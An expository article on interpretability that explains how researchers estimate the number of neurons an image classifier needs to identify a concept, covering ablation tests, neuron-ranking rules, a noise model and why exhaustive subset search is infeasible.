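# How many neurons an image classifier needs to identify a concept: estimating the number by ablation

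## What is being counted

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "bicycle". Between the pixels and the final answer, it computes several layers of intermediate numbers. The units that produce these numbers are the network's neurons, and each responds more strongly to some pictures than to others. To estimate how many neurons the network needs to tell cats from everything else, researchers rank the neurons in one layer by how much each seems to matter for cats. They then disable, or ablate, all but the top few and look for the smallest group that still picks out cats at an accuracy they fixed in advance.

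### From pixels to class scores

Much of the early counting work used AlexNet, a classifier from 2012 that is tiny by current standards and has an easy layout to follow. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes it layer by layer. The input is a grid of 224 × 224 pixels. The first layer has 96 filters, each a grid of learned weights 11 pixels on a side. The network lays a filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it, adds up the products and sets a negative total to zero. It then shifts the filter four pixels along and repeats this until it has covered the picture. The result is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer runs its own filters over these maps, and so on through five layers of this type, called convolutional layers.

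Three fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron computes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer. The first two have 4,096 neurons each. The last has 1,000, one for each class, and a function called softmax turns its sums into probabilities that add up to one. The layers between the pixels and this last layer are called hidden layers.

In the last hidden layer, a neuron gives one number per picture, its activation. In a convolutional layer, each filter has an activation at every position. AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 filters on a 6 × 6 grid, which makes 9,216 numbers. For counting purposes, the neuron is the whole filter (papers also say unit or channel), so its 36 values have to be reduced to one. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) used the largest of the 36. *Net2Vec* (Fong and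 Vedaldi, 2018) used the average when testing whether a picture contained a concept. The choice can matter because a small cat in one corner may produce a high maximum and a low average.

Either way, collapsing the activations discards the positions. Agrawal and colleagues found that this reduced classification accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, only slightly, from 43.2% to 41.5%. For object detection, where the system must also locate the object, the score dropped from 47.6 to 25.4. A count made on collapsed activations therefore applies to recognising a concept somewhere in the picture, and is of little use for estimating how many neurons are needed to locate it.

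After this step, a layer of *d* neurons describes every picture by *d* numbers, as a row in a spreadsheet might describe a house by its floor area and age. Each neuron is a column, an attribute of the picture. The network learns these attributes in training, without anyone choosing them. Some are surprisingly useful on their own. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, after training it to recognise 365 kinds of scene, none of them "airplane". They classified an image as an airplane if the peak activation of neuron 150 in the last convolutional layer was above 23.4. This separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

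Papers use the word "attribute" in different ways. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) uses "unit attributes" for properties of the neuron itself, such as the total size of its weights or its selectivity (how much more it responds to one class than to the rest). These properties describe the neuron across a whole collection of pictures, whereas an activation describes its response to one picture. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020), attributes are facts about a photograph that a person could have written down, such as the sitter's gender or the camera's viewpoint, and "named attributes" is a better term for them.

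### The required count

Take a concept *c*, meaning a set of images that share something: one of the network's output classes, or any other property for which labels exist. Take a layer *L* with *d* neurons, and a ranking rule *r* that puts them in order of apparent importance for *c*. The first *k* neurons in that order are the top-*k* set, *T*ₖ. Two more choices are the removal method *m*, which settles what happens to the neurons outside the set, and the score *s*, for instance the percentage of test pictures sorted correctly into "cat" and "not cat" when only *T*ₖ is available. With a threshold *t* for that score, the required count is

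K(c, L, r, m, s, t) = min { k : s(Tₖ) ≥ t }

or, in words, the smallest *k* for which the top-*k* set scores at least *t*.

All six items in the bracket can move the number. Bau and colleagues' results for the class "ski resort" make a convenient example. With all 512 neurons of VGG-16's last convolutional layer in place, the network told ski resorts from other scenes 81.4% of the time, again with guessing at 50%. They then forced 492 neurons to zero and left the 20 whose individual removal had hurt ski resorts most. Accuracy was 77.7%. At a threshold of 75% the required count is thus at most 20, while at a threshold of 80% a set of 20 fails. The effect of the threshold can be large: for cats, Agrawal and colleagues needed 2 filters to reach half of full performance and 20 to reach nine tenths of it. (Full performance is the score with every neuron in the layer available. As long as *t* is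 no higher than that, a required count exists, since *k* = *d* brings the whole layer back.)

The definition uses the smallest *k* at which the score crosses the threshold, but the score may fall below the threshold again at larger *k*. Fong and Vedaldi used filters to mark which pixels belong to a concept, and for materials and object parts the score peaked at 8 filters, then fell as they added more. Bau and colleagues likewise found that removing the least important neurons can improve accuracy on a class. A curve of score against *k* is therefore more informative than the count alone.

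Researchers also rarely try every *k*. Agrawal and colleagues tried 17 values, with none between 50 and 80, so an entry of 80 in their results means that 50 filters were too few and 80 were enough. The smallest sufficient number could be anywhere from 51 to 80.

A different quantity is easy to confuse with the required count, namely the size of the smallest set of neurons, chosen in any way at all, that reaches the threshold:

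K* = min { |S| : S ⊆ L, s(S) ≥ t }

The top-*k* set that passes the test is one of the sets *S*, so K* cannot be larger than K, but it can easily be smaller. Suppose neurons A and B are near-duplicates that both respond to fur, C responds to whiskers, and fur and whiskers together are enough to identify a cat. A ranking that scores neurons one at a time may well put them in the order A, B, C, which gives a required count of 3, although A and C would be enough. Published counts are nearly always K, because there are far too many possible sets to search. They are therefore upper bounds on K* for the same removal method, score and threshold.

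A report of the count should also give the size of the layer. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a language model must keep on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave its predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest model in the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose about twentyfold. The percentages alone would suggest that larger models need fewer neurons.

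### Grandmother cells and distributed codes

Interest in such counts goes back to an argument about brains. In 1969 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT a story about a surgeon who removed the brain cells that encoded a patient's mother, then looked for grandmother cells. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the term to this joke. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that stands for one complex, specific thing. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed a similar idea at about the same time, calling the cells "gnostic units". Barwich objects that nobody defined grandmother cells precisely enough to settle, for example, whether one should respond to a person's own grandmother or to any grandmother. The "Jennifer Aniston neuron", a famous candidate from the human brain, has the same problem. According to *How Human Single-Neuron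 Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it responded to pictures of the actress, but not when she stood next to Brad Pitt, and it also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

Artificial networks allow a stricter definition, because researchers can show them any number of pictures. Agrawal and colleagues define a grandmother cell for cats as a filter that fires strongly on all cats and on nothing else. Even if the ten pictures that excite a filter most are all cats, it may respond weakly to thousands of other cats. The opposite of a grandmother cell is a distributed code, in which a group of neurons separates cats from everything else but no single neuron does.

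In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin define a code as distributed when the category can only be determined from several cells *and* the patterns for different categories overlap. The required count measures whether several neurons are needed, but not whether the patterns overlap. A neuron that fires for both cats and fire engines would give a count of one in a test of cats against flowers, even though it is not a grandmother cell. Collins and Jin also allow a group of cells to fill the role of a grandmother cell, so a count of 20 is compatible with a grandmother system if those 20 neurons respond only to cats. Fong and Vedaldi tested the two properties separately and found that most concepts needed several filters and that filters often helped to encode several concepts, which supports a distributed code on both criteria.

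As Fong and Vedaldi point out, a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts to encode. AlexNet's fifth layer, for example, has 256 filters, so it cannot devote one to each of 1,000 classes. Concepts can instead be assigned combinations of neurons. By a bound in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), 256 neurons are enough to give each of 32,896 concepts its own set of one or two neurons, though this does not show whether the network could tell the concepts apart with those sets. When unrelated concepts share neurons in this way, researchers call it superposition.

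The last hidden layer is a better place to look for grandmother cells, because it has 4,096 neurons for 1,000 classes, more than enough for each class to have its own. Gale and colleagues examined 2,239 of these neurons, along with most of the fifth layer and most of the first fully connected layer, and found none that came close to being a grandmother cell. Even the most selective neurons missed many pictures of their class, fired for many pictures outside it, or both. In 2014, however, Agrawal and colleagues had reported filters resembling grandmother cells for a few classes, including bicycles, people and cats.

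More recently, Cammarata reported in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in an improved version of the image classifier InceptionV1 are easy to interpret. In small versions of that network, one neuron covers many kinds of car, but in larger ones it splits into neurons for specific cars. If that is right, the number of neurons needed to identify "car" may well rise as a network grows, even if each neuron stays easy to interpret. A neuron with a clear label can also respond to images that don't match it. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), a neuron with the confirmed label "snowy mountain" was active for 95% of the pictures of snowy mountains and for 53% of the others.

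This matters to anyone who hopes to interpret or edit a network one neuron at a time. If a single neuron represented beds, its activation would show whether the network had detected a bed, and zeroing it would remove the network's ability to detect beds without affecting anything else. Zhou and colleagues zeroed a bed neuron in an AlexNet trained to classify 365 kinds of places. Accuracy over all classes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Someone trying to impair only the recognition of youth hostels would therefore have impaired the recognition of bedrooms too.

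Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact. Similarly, a high count in an image classifier could mean that many neurons have to be changed to stop it identifying a concept, even though each one can be interpreted.

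### The steps of the measurement

Researchers first choose a concept, the other images it must be distinguished from, and a layer, then record every neuron's activation on every image. They use one batch of images to rank the neurons, then ablate some of them by replacing each one's activation with a value such as zero or its own average. A keep-only test ablates every neuron in the layer except the top *k*, to see whether those *k* are sufficient. A removal test ablates only the top *k*, to see whether the network can do without them. Some researchers train a new linear classifier on the kept neurons alone (a refitted classifier) instead of using the network's own output layer. Researchers score the result on images not used for the ranking, and raise *k* until the score crosses a threshold between chance level (what a classifier with no information about the concept would get) and full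 performance. Finally, they repeat the test with *k* randomly chosen neurons, the random-*k* control, because in some layers almost any small set of neurons does fairly well.

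## Choosing the concept, its alternatives and the layer

The concept, its alternatives and the layer determine how hard the task is, and a researcher chooses all three before ranking or disabling any neurons. Telling cats from fire engines takes less information than telling a tabby from a Persian, and both tasks are easier from a layer near the output than from one near the pixels. Two estimates of how many neurons are needed to identify "cat" can therefore differ widely, even in the same network.

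### Output classes and named attributes

The obvious concept to pick is one of the network's output classes, because the network was trained to separate them. Named attributes, such as the shape of a bird's bill or the presence of a bathtub, are usually harder to read out of a layer. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) took the features that ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, had learned from ImageNet, and trained a linear classifier on them for each named attribute in two collections of photographs. They measured average precision, which is high when the pictures a classifier ranks highest contain the concept, and adjusted it so that rare and common concepts could be compared. The median score was 7.6% for everyday objects, parts and textures, compared with 37.5% for scene classes, and 2.3% for bird attributes, compared with 65.9% for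 bird species.

"Bathroom", for example, scored 43.3%, above "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%) and "bathtub" (11.1%). There were exceptions, such as "tennis court" at 74.0%. Part of the gap arises because the networks behind the class scores had learned those classes through all their layers, while each attribute got only a linear classifier on features learned for something else. Whatever the cause, if the whole layer identifies bathtubs poorly, a fixed threshold such as 90% accuracy may be unreachable at any *k*.

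Agrawal and colleagues provide a comparison within one network. Their AlexNet had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and they counted the neurons it needed for each of the 20 classes in PASCAL, a smaller collection. They then continued training the network on PASCAL itself and counted again. In the last hidden layer, the median number of neurons needed for 90% of full performance fell from 36 to between 7 and 8. In the fifth layer it only fell from 40 to 35. So it matters a good deal whether the network trained on the concept, but mostly in the layers closest to the output. (Named attributes also differ among themselves, as Fong and Vedaldi found for objects, parts and materials.)

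### What the concept is up against

With a single alternative, the difficulty of identifying a concept depends on how similar the alternative is. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025) tested roughly a million pairs of ImageNet concepts on a network they had trained to predict activity in the human visual cortex. For each pair, they built a classifier from five examples of each concept. The classifiers made fewer errors when the two concepts were further apart in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. An ordinary image classifier probably behaves similarly. If so, telling a cat from a dog takes more neurons than telling a cat from a truck.

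Testing cats against all other classes together is stricter than testing them against each class in turn. If cats sit in the middle of a scatter plot with the other classes in a ring around them, a straight line can separate them from any one class but not from all of them at once. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports an experiment on artificial data of this kind with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses data through neurons of which only a few are active at a time. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of the concept's examples found with the share of flagged examples that are correct. For a surrounded concept, F1 rose from 0.405 with one neuron to 0.887 with seven, whereas one neuron could reach a perfect score for a concept at the edge of the plot.

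Average accuracy can move in the opposite direction, though. If most of the other pictures show trucks and mountains, a classifier that mistakes every fox for a cat will do well on "cat against everything else" but badly on "cat against fox". A report of the count should therefore include the mix of negatives.

The most demanding version of the task requires the network to pick "cat" out of all 1,000 classes. Guessing succeeds 0.1% of the time, compared with 50% in a two-way choice, so scores from the two tasks are not comparable without a correction for chance. The cat score must also exceed all 999 others. If it exceeded each of them on 99.9% of cat pictures, and these comparisons were independent, it would be the highest score on only 37% of the pictures. The comparisons are not independent, since they all involve the same cat score, but a set of neurons that easily separates cats from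 non-cats may still fail at this task.

Even with the same two classes, it matters which one is the target. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure that depends on this choice. It uses a flat boundary that keeps every example of the target class on one side, with as few competitors as possible. The score is one minus the ratio of those competitors to target examples. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1, 8, 9 and 10 on four cats, and 2, 3 and 4 on three dogs. If cats are the target, a cut-off that keeps them all also lets in all three dogs, so the score is 0.25. If dogs are the target, the cut-off lets in only one cat, and the score is 0.67. The cat with an activation of 1 causes the difference. Most neuron counts tolerate a few missed examples, so a single outlier affects them less, but a varied class is still harder to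 gather on one side than a uniform one.

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, use manifold capacity, which is closely related in theory to the required count but doesn't involve choosing a target concept. To compute its simulated form, they randomly split all the classes into two groups, compress the layer into a few random mixtures of its neurons, and look for the smallest number of mixtures at which a linear boundary still separates the groups. A smaller number means a higher capacity. Because this measure averages over random splits and mixtures, it describes how well a layer separates classes in general and doesn't give a count for a particular concept, such as cats.

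### Which pictures, and in what proportions

Photographs of cats usually contain other things too, so in whole pictures a neuron that responds to sofas may rank high for "cat" because cats lie on sofas. Agrawal and colleagues wanted a neuron's response to come from the object and not from the background, so they classified crops, using the boxes that people had already drawn around the objects in PASCAL. Cropping makes the task easier because the object fills the frame, but also harder because it removes clues from the surroundings. It also changes the negatives, since cats were compared only with objects from the 19 other classes and never with an empty room.

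The image collection also matters. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues found the direction in one network's activations that best indicated the concept, once with each of two collections. Each direction usually identified its concept well within its own collection, but the cosine similarity between the two averaged only 0.078, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. One possible reason is that concepts were much more common in one collection than in the other. Dogs, for instance, appeared in 12% of one and 0.5% of the other. A top-*k* set chosen on one collection may therefore be a poor choice for another.

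Researchers often test on equal numbers of cats and non-cats. In natural proportions, cats might be one picture in a thousand, and plain accuracy is then useless because a classifier that always answers "not a cat" is right 99.9% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on cats and on non-cats, avoids this problem, but it can stay high even when most of the pictures flagged as cats are not cats. A classifier that is right about 95% of cats and 95% of other pictures has a balanced accuracy of 95% whatever the proportion of cats. On 100 cats and 100 others, it flags 95 cats and 5 non-cats, and its F1 is 95%. On 100 cats and 99,900 others, it flags 95 cats and 4,995 non-cats, so fewer than 2% of the pictures it flags are cats, and its F1 is under 4%.

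Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, systematically tested such scores. They took concepts that matched a neuron's activations, doubled the size of each by adding random pictures, and checked whether the score fell, as it should. F1 fell for 99.8% of neurons, but balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54%. Balanced accuracy did badly because the concepts were rare. In simulations where the concept covered more than a tenth of the pictures, nearly every score they tried passed. A count based on balanced accuracy is still usable, but it is the number of neurons needed to sort an even mixture of pictures with and without the concept. Finding the cats in a large photo library, where few pictures show one, would take more neurons.

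### The layer, and one number per neuron

Deeper layers generally make concepts easier to separate. St-Yves and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio between concepts rose almost without interruption from the first layer to the last in AlexNet and the deeper ResNet50. Agrawal and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each layer of AlexNet to recognise the PASCAL classes in whole photographs. Average precision was 25.1% for the first layer, 65.6% for the fifth and 74.1% for the last hidden layer.

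Before the extra training on PASCAL, the fifth layer and the last hidden layer needed similar numbers of neurons, with medians of 40 and 36, although the fifth layer has 256 neurons and the last hidden layer has 4,096. These results do not establish that the required count falls with depth. Each layer's threshold was 90% of its own full performance, so a layer that performed better had to reach a higher level.

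The score of a whole layer is also a poor guide to the count for a more basic reason. Wei and colleagues proved that a linear step that loses no information leaves their measure of separability unchanged, and that only the nonlinear activation function that follows can change it. But a linear step can spread a signal that one neuron carried alone over a hundred neurons, each of which mixes it with other signals. The count then goes up, even though the layer as a whole separates cats exactly as well as before. For the same reason, it matters whether researchers record activations before or after the activation function.

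The effect of reducing each neuron's map to one number depends on the layer. When Agrawal and colleagues took the maximum, average precision on PASCAL fell a little in the fifth layer, from 65.6% to 62.5%, and more in the second, from 45.3% to 40.1%. But it rose in the third layer, from 50.7% to 54.1%, and in the fourth as well. They had only about 5,000 training pictures, so perhaps the classifier did better with fewer numbers to overfit.

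Averaging activations over positions is riskier for small objects. An activation of 18 at one of 36 positions and zero at the rest averages 0.5, the same as an activation of 0.5 everywhere, so a small cat becomes hard to tell from a faint texture across the whole picture. With the maximum, one stray patch can be mistaken for a cat. Which is worse depends on object size, and cropping removes much of the difference.

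### How few neurons could be enough

Suppose that each concept has its own set of at most *k* neurons out of *d*, with no two concepts sharing the same set. *A Geometric View* gives the resulting limit on the number of concepts, *N*:

N ≤ (d choose 1) + (d choose 2) + … + (d choose k)

Here (d choose r) is the number of ways to pick *r* neurons out of *d*. The proof is just a count of the available sets. For AlexNet's fifth layer, with *d* = 256 and *k* = 2, the sum is 256 + 32,640, or the 32,896 sets mentioned in the introduction. That is far more than 1,000 concepts require. With sets of one or two, 45 neurons would be enough, and with no limit on set size, 10 would be enough.

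By this arithmetic, each of PASCAL's 20 classes could have its own neuron in the fifth layer, but Agrawal and colleagues found that it took between 15 and 100 neurons per class to reach 90% of full performance.

The bound shows only that there are enough labels for the concepts. For a pair of neurons to identify cats exactly, both must be active on every cat, and at least one must be inactive on every other picture. The bound doesn't guarantee that a network has such neurons. The "snowy mountain" neuron from the introduction was active for 95% of snowy mountains and 53% of other pictures. If a network had ten independent neurons like it, and a picture counted as a snowy mountain only when all ten were active, the false alarm rate would fall to 0.2%, but the rule would miss 40% of the snowy mountains. Each added neuron rules out more of the other pictures but also misses more snowy mountains.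 *A Geometric View* reports this trade-off in trained sparse autoencoders, where F1 often rose with the first few neurons and then fell.

The main problem with the counting is probably that it ignores how unreliable each neuron is, not that it treats neurons as on or off. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced every positive activation with 1, average precision fell only from 74.1% to 73.7% in the last hidden layer, and from 65.6% to 60.8% in the fifth. A classifier can compensate for unreliable neurons by adding up their evidence, without requiring all of them to agree. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many neurons it then needs.

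### How many neurons it takes to average out noise

Suppose each of *k* neurons has normally distributed activations on pictures of cats and on other pictures, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and a mean *D* higher for cats. *D* is the neuron's discriminability. Suppose too that within each group the activations of any two neurons have a correlation of *q*, so that when one is unusually active on a picture, the other tends to be as well.

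Since the neurons are interchangeable, the best linear rule is to add them up. The mean of the sum is *kD* higher for cats. Its variance is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*q*, because each neuron contributes 1 and each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs contributes *q*. Dividing the squared difference in means by the variance gives the square of the combined discriminability:

Dₖ² = k²D² / (k + k(k − 1)q) = kD² / (1 + (k − 1)q)

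With the cut-off halfway between the two means, each mean is Dₖ/2 standard deviations away from it. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean, then

balanced accuracy = Φ(Dₖ / 2)

With *D* = 1, one neuron is right 69% of the time. If the neurons are uncorrelated, Dₖ is the square root of *k*. An accuracy of 95% requires Dₖ to be at least 3.29, and therefore at least 11 neurons (3.29² ≈ 10.8). With a correlation of *q* = 0.1, however, Dₖ² stays below D²/q = 10, and accuracy levels off near 94%. Adding more neurons cannot raise it to 95%, because the noise they all share does not average out.

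| Balanced accuracy (D = 1) | q = 0 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 neurons | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 7 | 10 | 18 |
| 95% | 11 | 23 | never |
| 99% | 22 | never | never |

At 80% the correlation hardly matters, while at 95% it decides whether a count exists at all.

The earlier choices affect the neuron count mostly through *D*. A more similar alternative or an earlier layer lowers *D*. For uncorrelated neurons the count grows with 1/*D*², so halving *D* from 1 to 0.5 raises the count from 11 to 44. Testing on natural proportions can also raise it. If one picture in a thousand shows a cat, finding 95% of the cats with at least half of the flagged pictures correct takes 23 uncorrelated neurons at *D* = 1, about twice as many as 95% balanced accuracy requires.

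St-Yves and colleagues used a more general theory of the same form, in which the error rate is the tail of a normal distribution beyond a signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio falls when pictures of a concept vary along the line that joins the average activations of the two concepts. A positive *q* has this effect because pictures then vary most in the neurons' overall activity, which is also how cats differ from the rest. The theory predicted error rates very closely in their recordings of human brain activity, so the normal distribution may be a reasonable approximation for the combined signal even where the activations of single neurons are not normally distributed.

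Only about 27% of the values in AlexNet's fifth layer are above zero, so the values of single neurons are far from a bell curve. "Everything else" is a mixture of hundreds of classes and need not form one cluster with the same spread as the cats. Neurons also differ in *D*. A good ranking puts the strongest first, so accuracy rises faster at the start and flattens sooner than in the model. The model also assumes the best weights are known, whereas researchers have to estimate them from a limited number of pictures.

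The assumption that all pairs of neurons have the same correlation may be the most misleading, because correlation can help when neurons are unequal. Suppose one neuron has *D* = 1, another has *D* = 0 and so is no use for identifying cats on its own, and their correlation is 0.6. The second neuron then carries information about the noise in the first, and subtracting some of its activation from the first's raises the combined discriminability from 1 to 1.25 and the accuracy from 69% to 73%. A ranking that scores neurons one at a time would put the second neuron last.

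## Ranking the neurons

A ranking rule decides which neurons enter the top-*k* set first. If it ranks neurons that add nothing new highly, *k* must be larger before the set can identify cats, so two researchers who study the same layer and pictures can report different counts if they use different rules. The rules that need the least compute use only the activations. Others use a classifier's weights or run the network repeatedly with neurons disabled.

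### Scores from activations alone

Let aᵢ(x) be the activation of neuron *i* on picture *x*. One option is to treat the neuron as a cat detector in its own right. Sort the pictures from the highest activation to the lowest and go down the list. At each cat, work out the precision so far, meaning the share of pictures up to that point that show cats. The average of these values is the neuron's average precision. With *P* cats in the collection,

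APᵢ = (1/P) × Σ precision(x), summed over the cats

The result is 1 if every picture of a cat comes before every picture without one. If the neuron carries no information about cats, the result is close to the share of cat pictures in the collection.

A simpler score is the difference in mean activation:

Δᵢ = (mean of aᵢ on cats) − (mean of aᵢ on other pictures)

This depends on the neuron's scale, since activations ten times as large give a difference ten times as large. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the problem and gives the discriminability *D* from the model of noisy neurons. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, divided by the sum of the two means instead. For cats, their class selectivity index is

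selectivityᵢ = (μ_cat − μ_rest) / (μ_cat + μ_rest)

where μ_cat and μ_rest are the two means in Δᵢ. A neuron that fires only for cats scores 1, and one that fires equally for everything scores 0. Because the index is a ratio, it ignores how strongly the neuron fires. An average of 0.02 on cats and 0 elsewhere gives an index of 1, while averages of 10 and 5 give 0.33.

Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

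I(Tᵢ; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Tᵢ)

Here *Y* is the label, Tᵢ is the activation sorted into a few bins, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* that two bins, active and inactive, were enough, since finer bins hardly changed their rankings. Mutual information is also high for a neuron that is inactive for cats and active for everything else. Ranking by Δᵢ would put that neuron last unless the researcher ignores the sign.

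All these scores take little compute. The network processes each picture once, and the remaining work grows roughly in proportion to the number of pictures.

### Scores from weights, gradients and ablation

A linear classifier gives each picture a cat score,

s(x) = b + Σ wᵢaᵢ(x)

and the size of the weight wᵢ provides a ranking, which Agrawal and colleagues used in 2014 and Fong and Vedaldi in 2018. Weights have a scale problem of their own. If a neuron's activations were half as large, the classifier would need twice the weight to get the same effect, and the neuron would move up the ranking without having become any more useful. Weight times activation avoids this. For a whole collection of pictures, the natural version is wᵢΔᵢ, because these products add up to the gap between the average cat score and the average score of other pictures.

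In earlier layers, no single weight connects a neuron to the cat score, so the ranking uses the gradient instead, which is the change in the score per small increase in the neuron's activation. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every neuron. Gradient times activation can still underestimate a neuron's effect when the score levels off. Suppose the cat score rises until a neuron's activation reaches 1 and then stays flat. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, and so is the product, although setting the neuron to zero would reduce the score to zero.

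To deal with this, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed conductance, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. This takes many passes per picture. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) scores every neuron in models with billions of parameters, so it uses gradient times activation instead.

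Ablation measures importance more directly. Disable neuron *i* alone, run the test again and record the loss in accuracy:

lossᵢ = s(all neurons) − s(all neurons except i)

where *s* is again the test score. Bau and colleagues ranked neurons for "ski resort" in this way. It takes one run of the test per neuron, or 512 for the layer they studied, though each run only has to recompute the layers after the ablated one.

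The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are neurons and the winnings are accuracy. Put the neurons in a random order, add them one at a time, and record how much accuracy rises when neuron *i* joins. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

φᵢ = average of [s(S and i) − s(S)]

where *S* is the set of neurons that joined before *i*. An exact calculation for 512 neurons would involve about 10¹⁵⁴ different sets. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated the values by sampling, with an algorithm designed to find the top neurons quickly. When they removed the 30 filters with the highest values from Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, its accuracy collapsed.

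Greedy selection starts with the best single neuron, then repeatedly adds whichever neuron raises accuracy most, given those already in the set. Picking 20 neurons out of 512 this way takes 10,050 runs of the test. Zhou and colleagues used the reverse procedure on the fifth layer of AlexNet, at each step ablating the neuron whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on the class fell by about 28% on average after five neurons were ablated and by more than 40% after ten, while ablating random neurons made almost no difference.

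### How copies mislead a ranking

A numerical example of the earlier case of near-duplicate neurons has three neurons, each either active or silent. Neurons 1 and 2 are copies, active on the same 60% of cat pictures, and neuron 3 is active on the other 40%. None of them is active on any other pictures, and a picture counts as a cat if any available neuron is active.

On its own, neuron 1 correctly classifies 60% of the cats and all the other pictures, so its balanced accuracy is 0.8. Neuron 2 also scores 0.8, and neuron 3 scores 0.7. Ranking by these scores puts the two copies, neurons 1 and 2, first. But together they score only 0.8, because neuron 2 detects no cats that neuron 1 misses. Neurons 1 and 3 together score 1.0. At a threshold of 95%, the ranking therefore gives a required count of 3, although the smallest sufficient set has 2 neurons.

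The other rules give the following results on equal numbers of cat pictures and other pictures. The weights come from the linear classifier that separates the two groups by the widest margin.

| Ranking rule | Neurons 1 and 2 | Neuron 3 | Required count at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.80 each | 0.70 | 3 |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.60 each | 0.40 | 3 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.40 each | 0.24 | 3 |
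| Class selectivity index | 1 each | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Classifier weight | 1 each | 2 | 2 |
| Weight × difference in mean | 0.6 each | 0.8 | 2 |
| Accuracy lost when ablated alone | 0 each | 0.20 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.15 each | 0.20 | 2 |
| Greedy selection | one picked first | picked second | 2 |

The rules that reach 2 all take the other neurons into account, but each can fail too. If neuron 3 also had a copy, ablating any one neuron would change nothing, so all four would score zero. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2021) raises this as a general objection to ablating neurons one at a time.

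Shapley values split the credit among copies, so all of them can rank too low. If four copies are active on the same 60% of cats and two other neurons are each active on a separate 20%, each copy gets 0.075 and each of the other two gets 0.1. The Shapley ranking puts those two first and therefore needs three neurons to reach a threshold of 75%, although any one copy would have been enough.

Greedy selection can choose more neurons than necessary, because the best single neuron may not belong to the smallest sufficient set. Suppose neuron B is active on one half of the cats, neuron C on the other half, and neuron A on 60% of them, drawn equally from both halves. Greedy selection picks A first and then has to add both B and C to cover the remaining cats, although B and C alone cover all of them.

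Some neurons are useful only in combination. In an example from Amjad and colleagues, neither of two neurons alone has any mutual information with the class, but together they determine it completely, because the class depends on whether exactly one of them is active. Every score based on single neurons misses such a pair, and greedy selection gains nothing by adding either one first. A linear classifier couldn't use the pair, though later layers of a network could. The neuron with *D* = 0 in the model of noisy neurons is a milder case. It helps by cancelling noise in its neighbour. The best linear classifier gives it a weight 0.6 times the size of the neighbour's, so ranking by weight would find it, but weight times difference in mean would give it a score of zero.

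This kind of redundancy also occurs in trained networks. Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ablated neurons in order of scores such as mutual information. In the fourth hidden layer, which has 500 neurons, the top 100 or so were enough for full performance, but they had to ablate about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify. A keep-only test and a removal test on this layer would give very different numbers, even with the same ranking.

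### Why nobody searches every subset

Trying every set of neurons would find the true minimum, and this is feasible for very small sets. A layer of 256 neurons has only about 2.8 million sets of three. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) includes an exhaustive search for the best single neuron, with a separate classifier for every neuron and concept. But a 256-neuron layer has about 3 × 10²⁹ sets of 20, which would take around nine trillion years to search at a billion sets per second.

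Even if every neuron is active only on cats, finding the fewest neurons that cover all the cats is the set cover problem. This problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For 1,000 cats, greedy selection is guaranteed to need at most about 7.5 times the minimum number of neurons, but the guarantee no longer holds when neurons also respond to other pictures, as real ones do.

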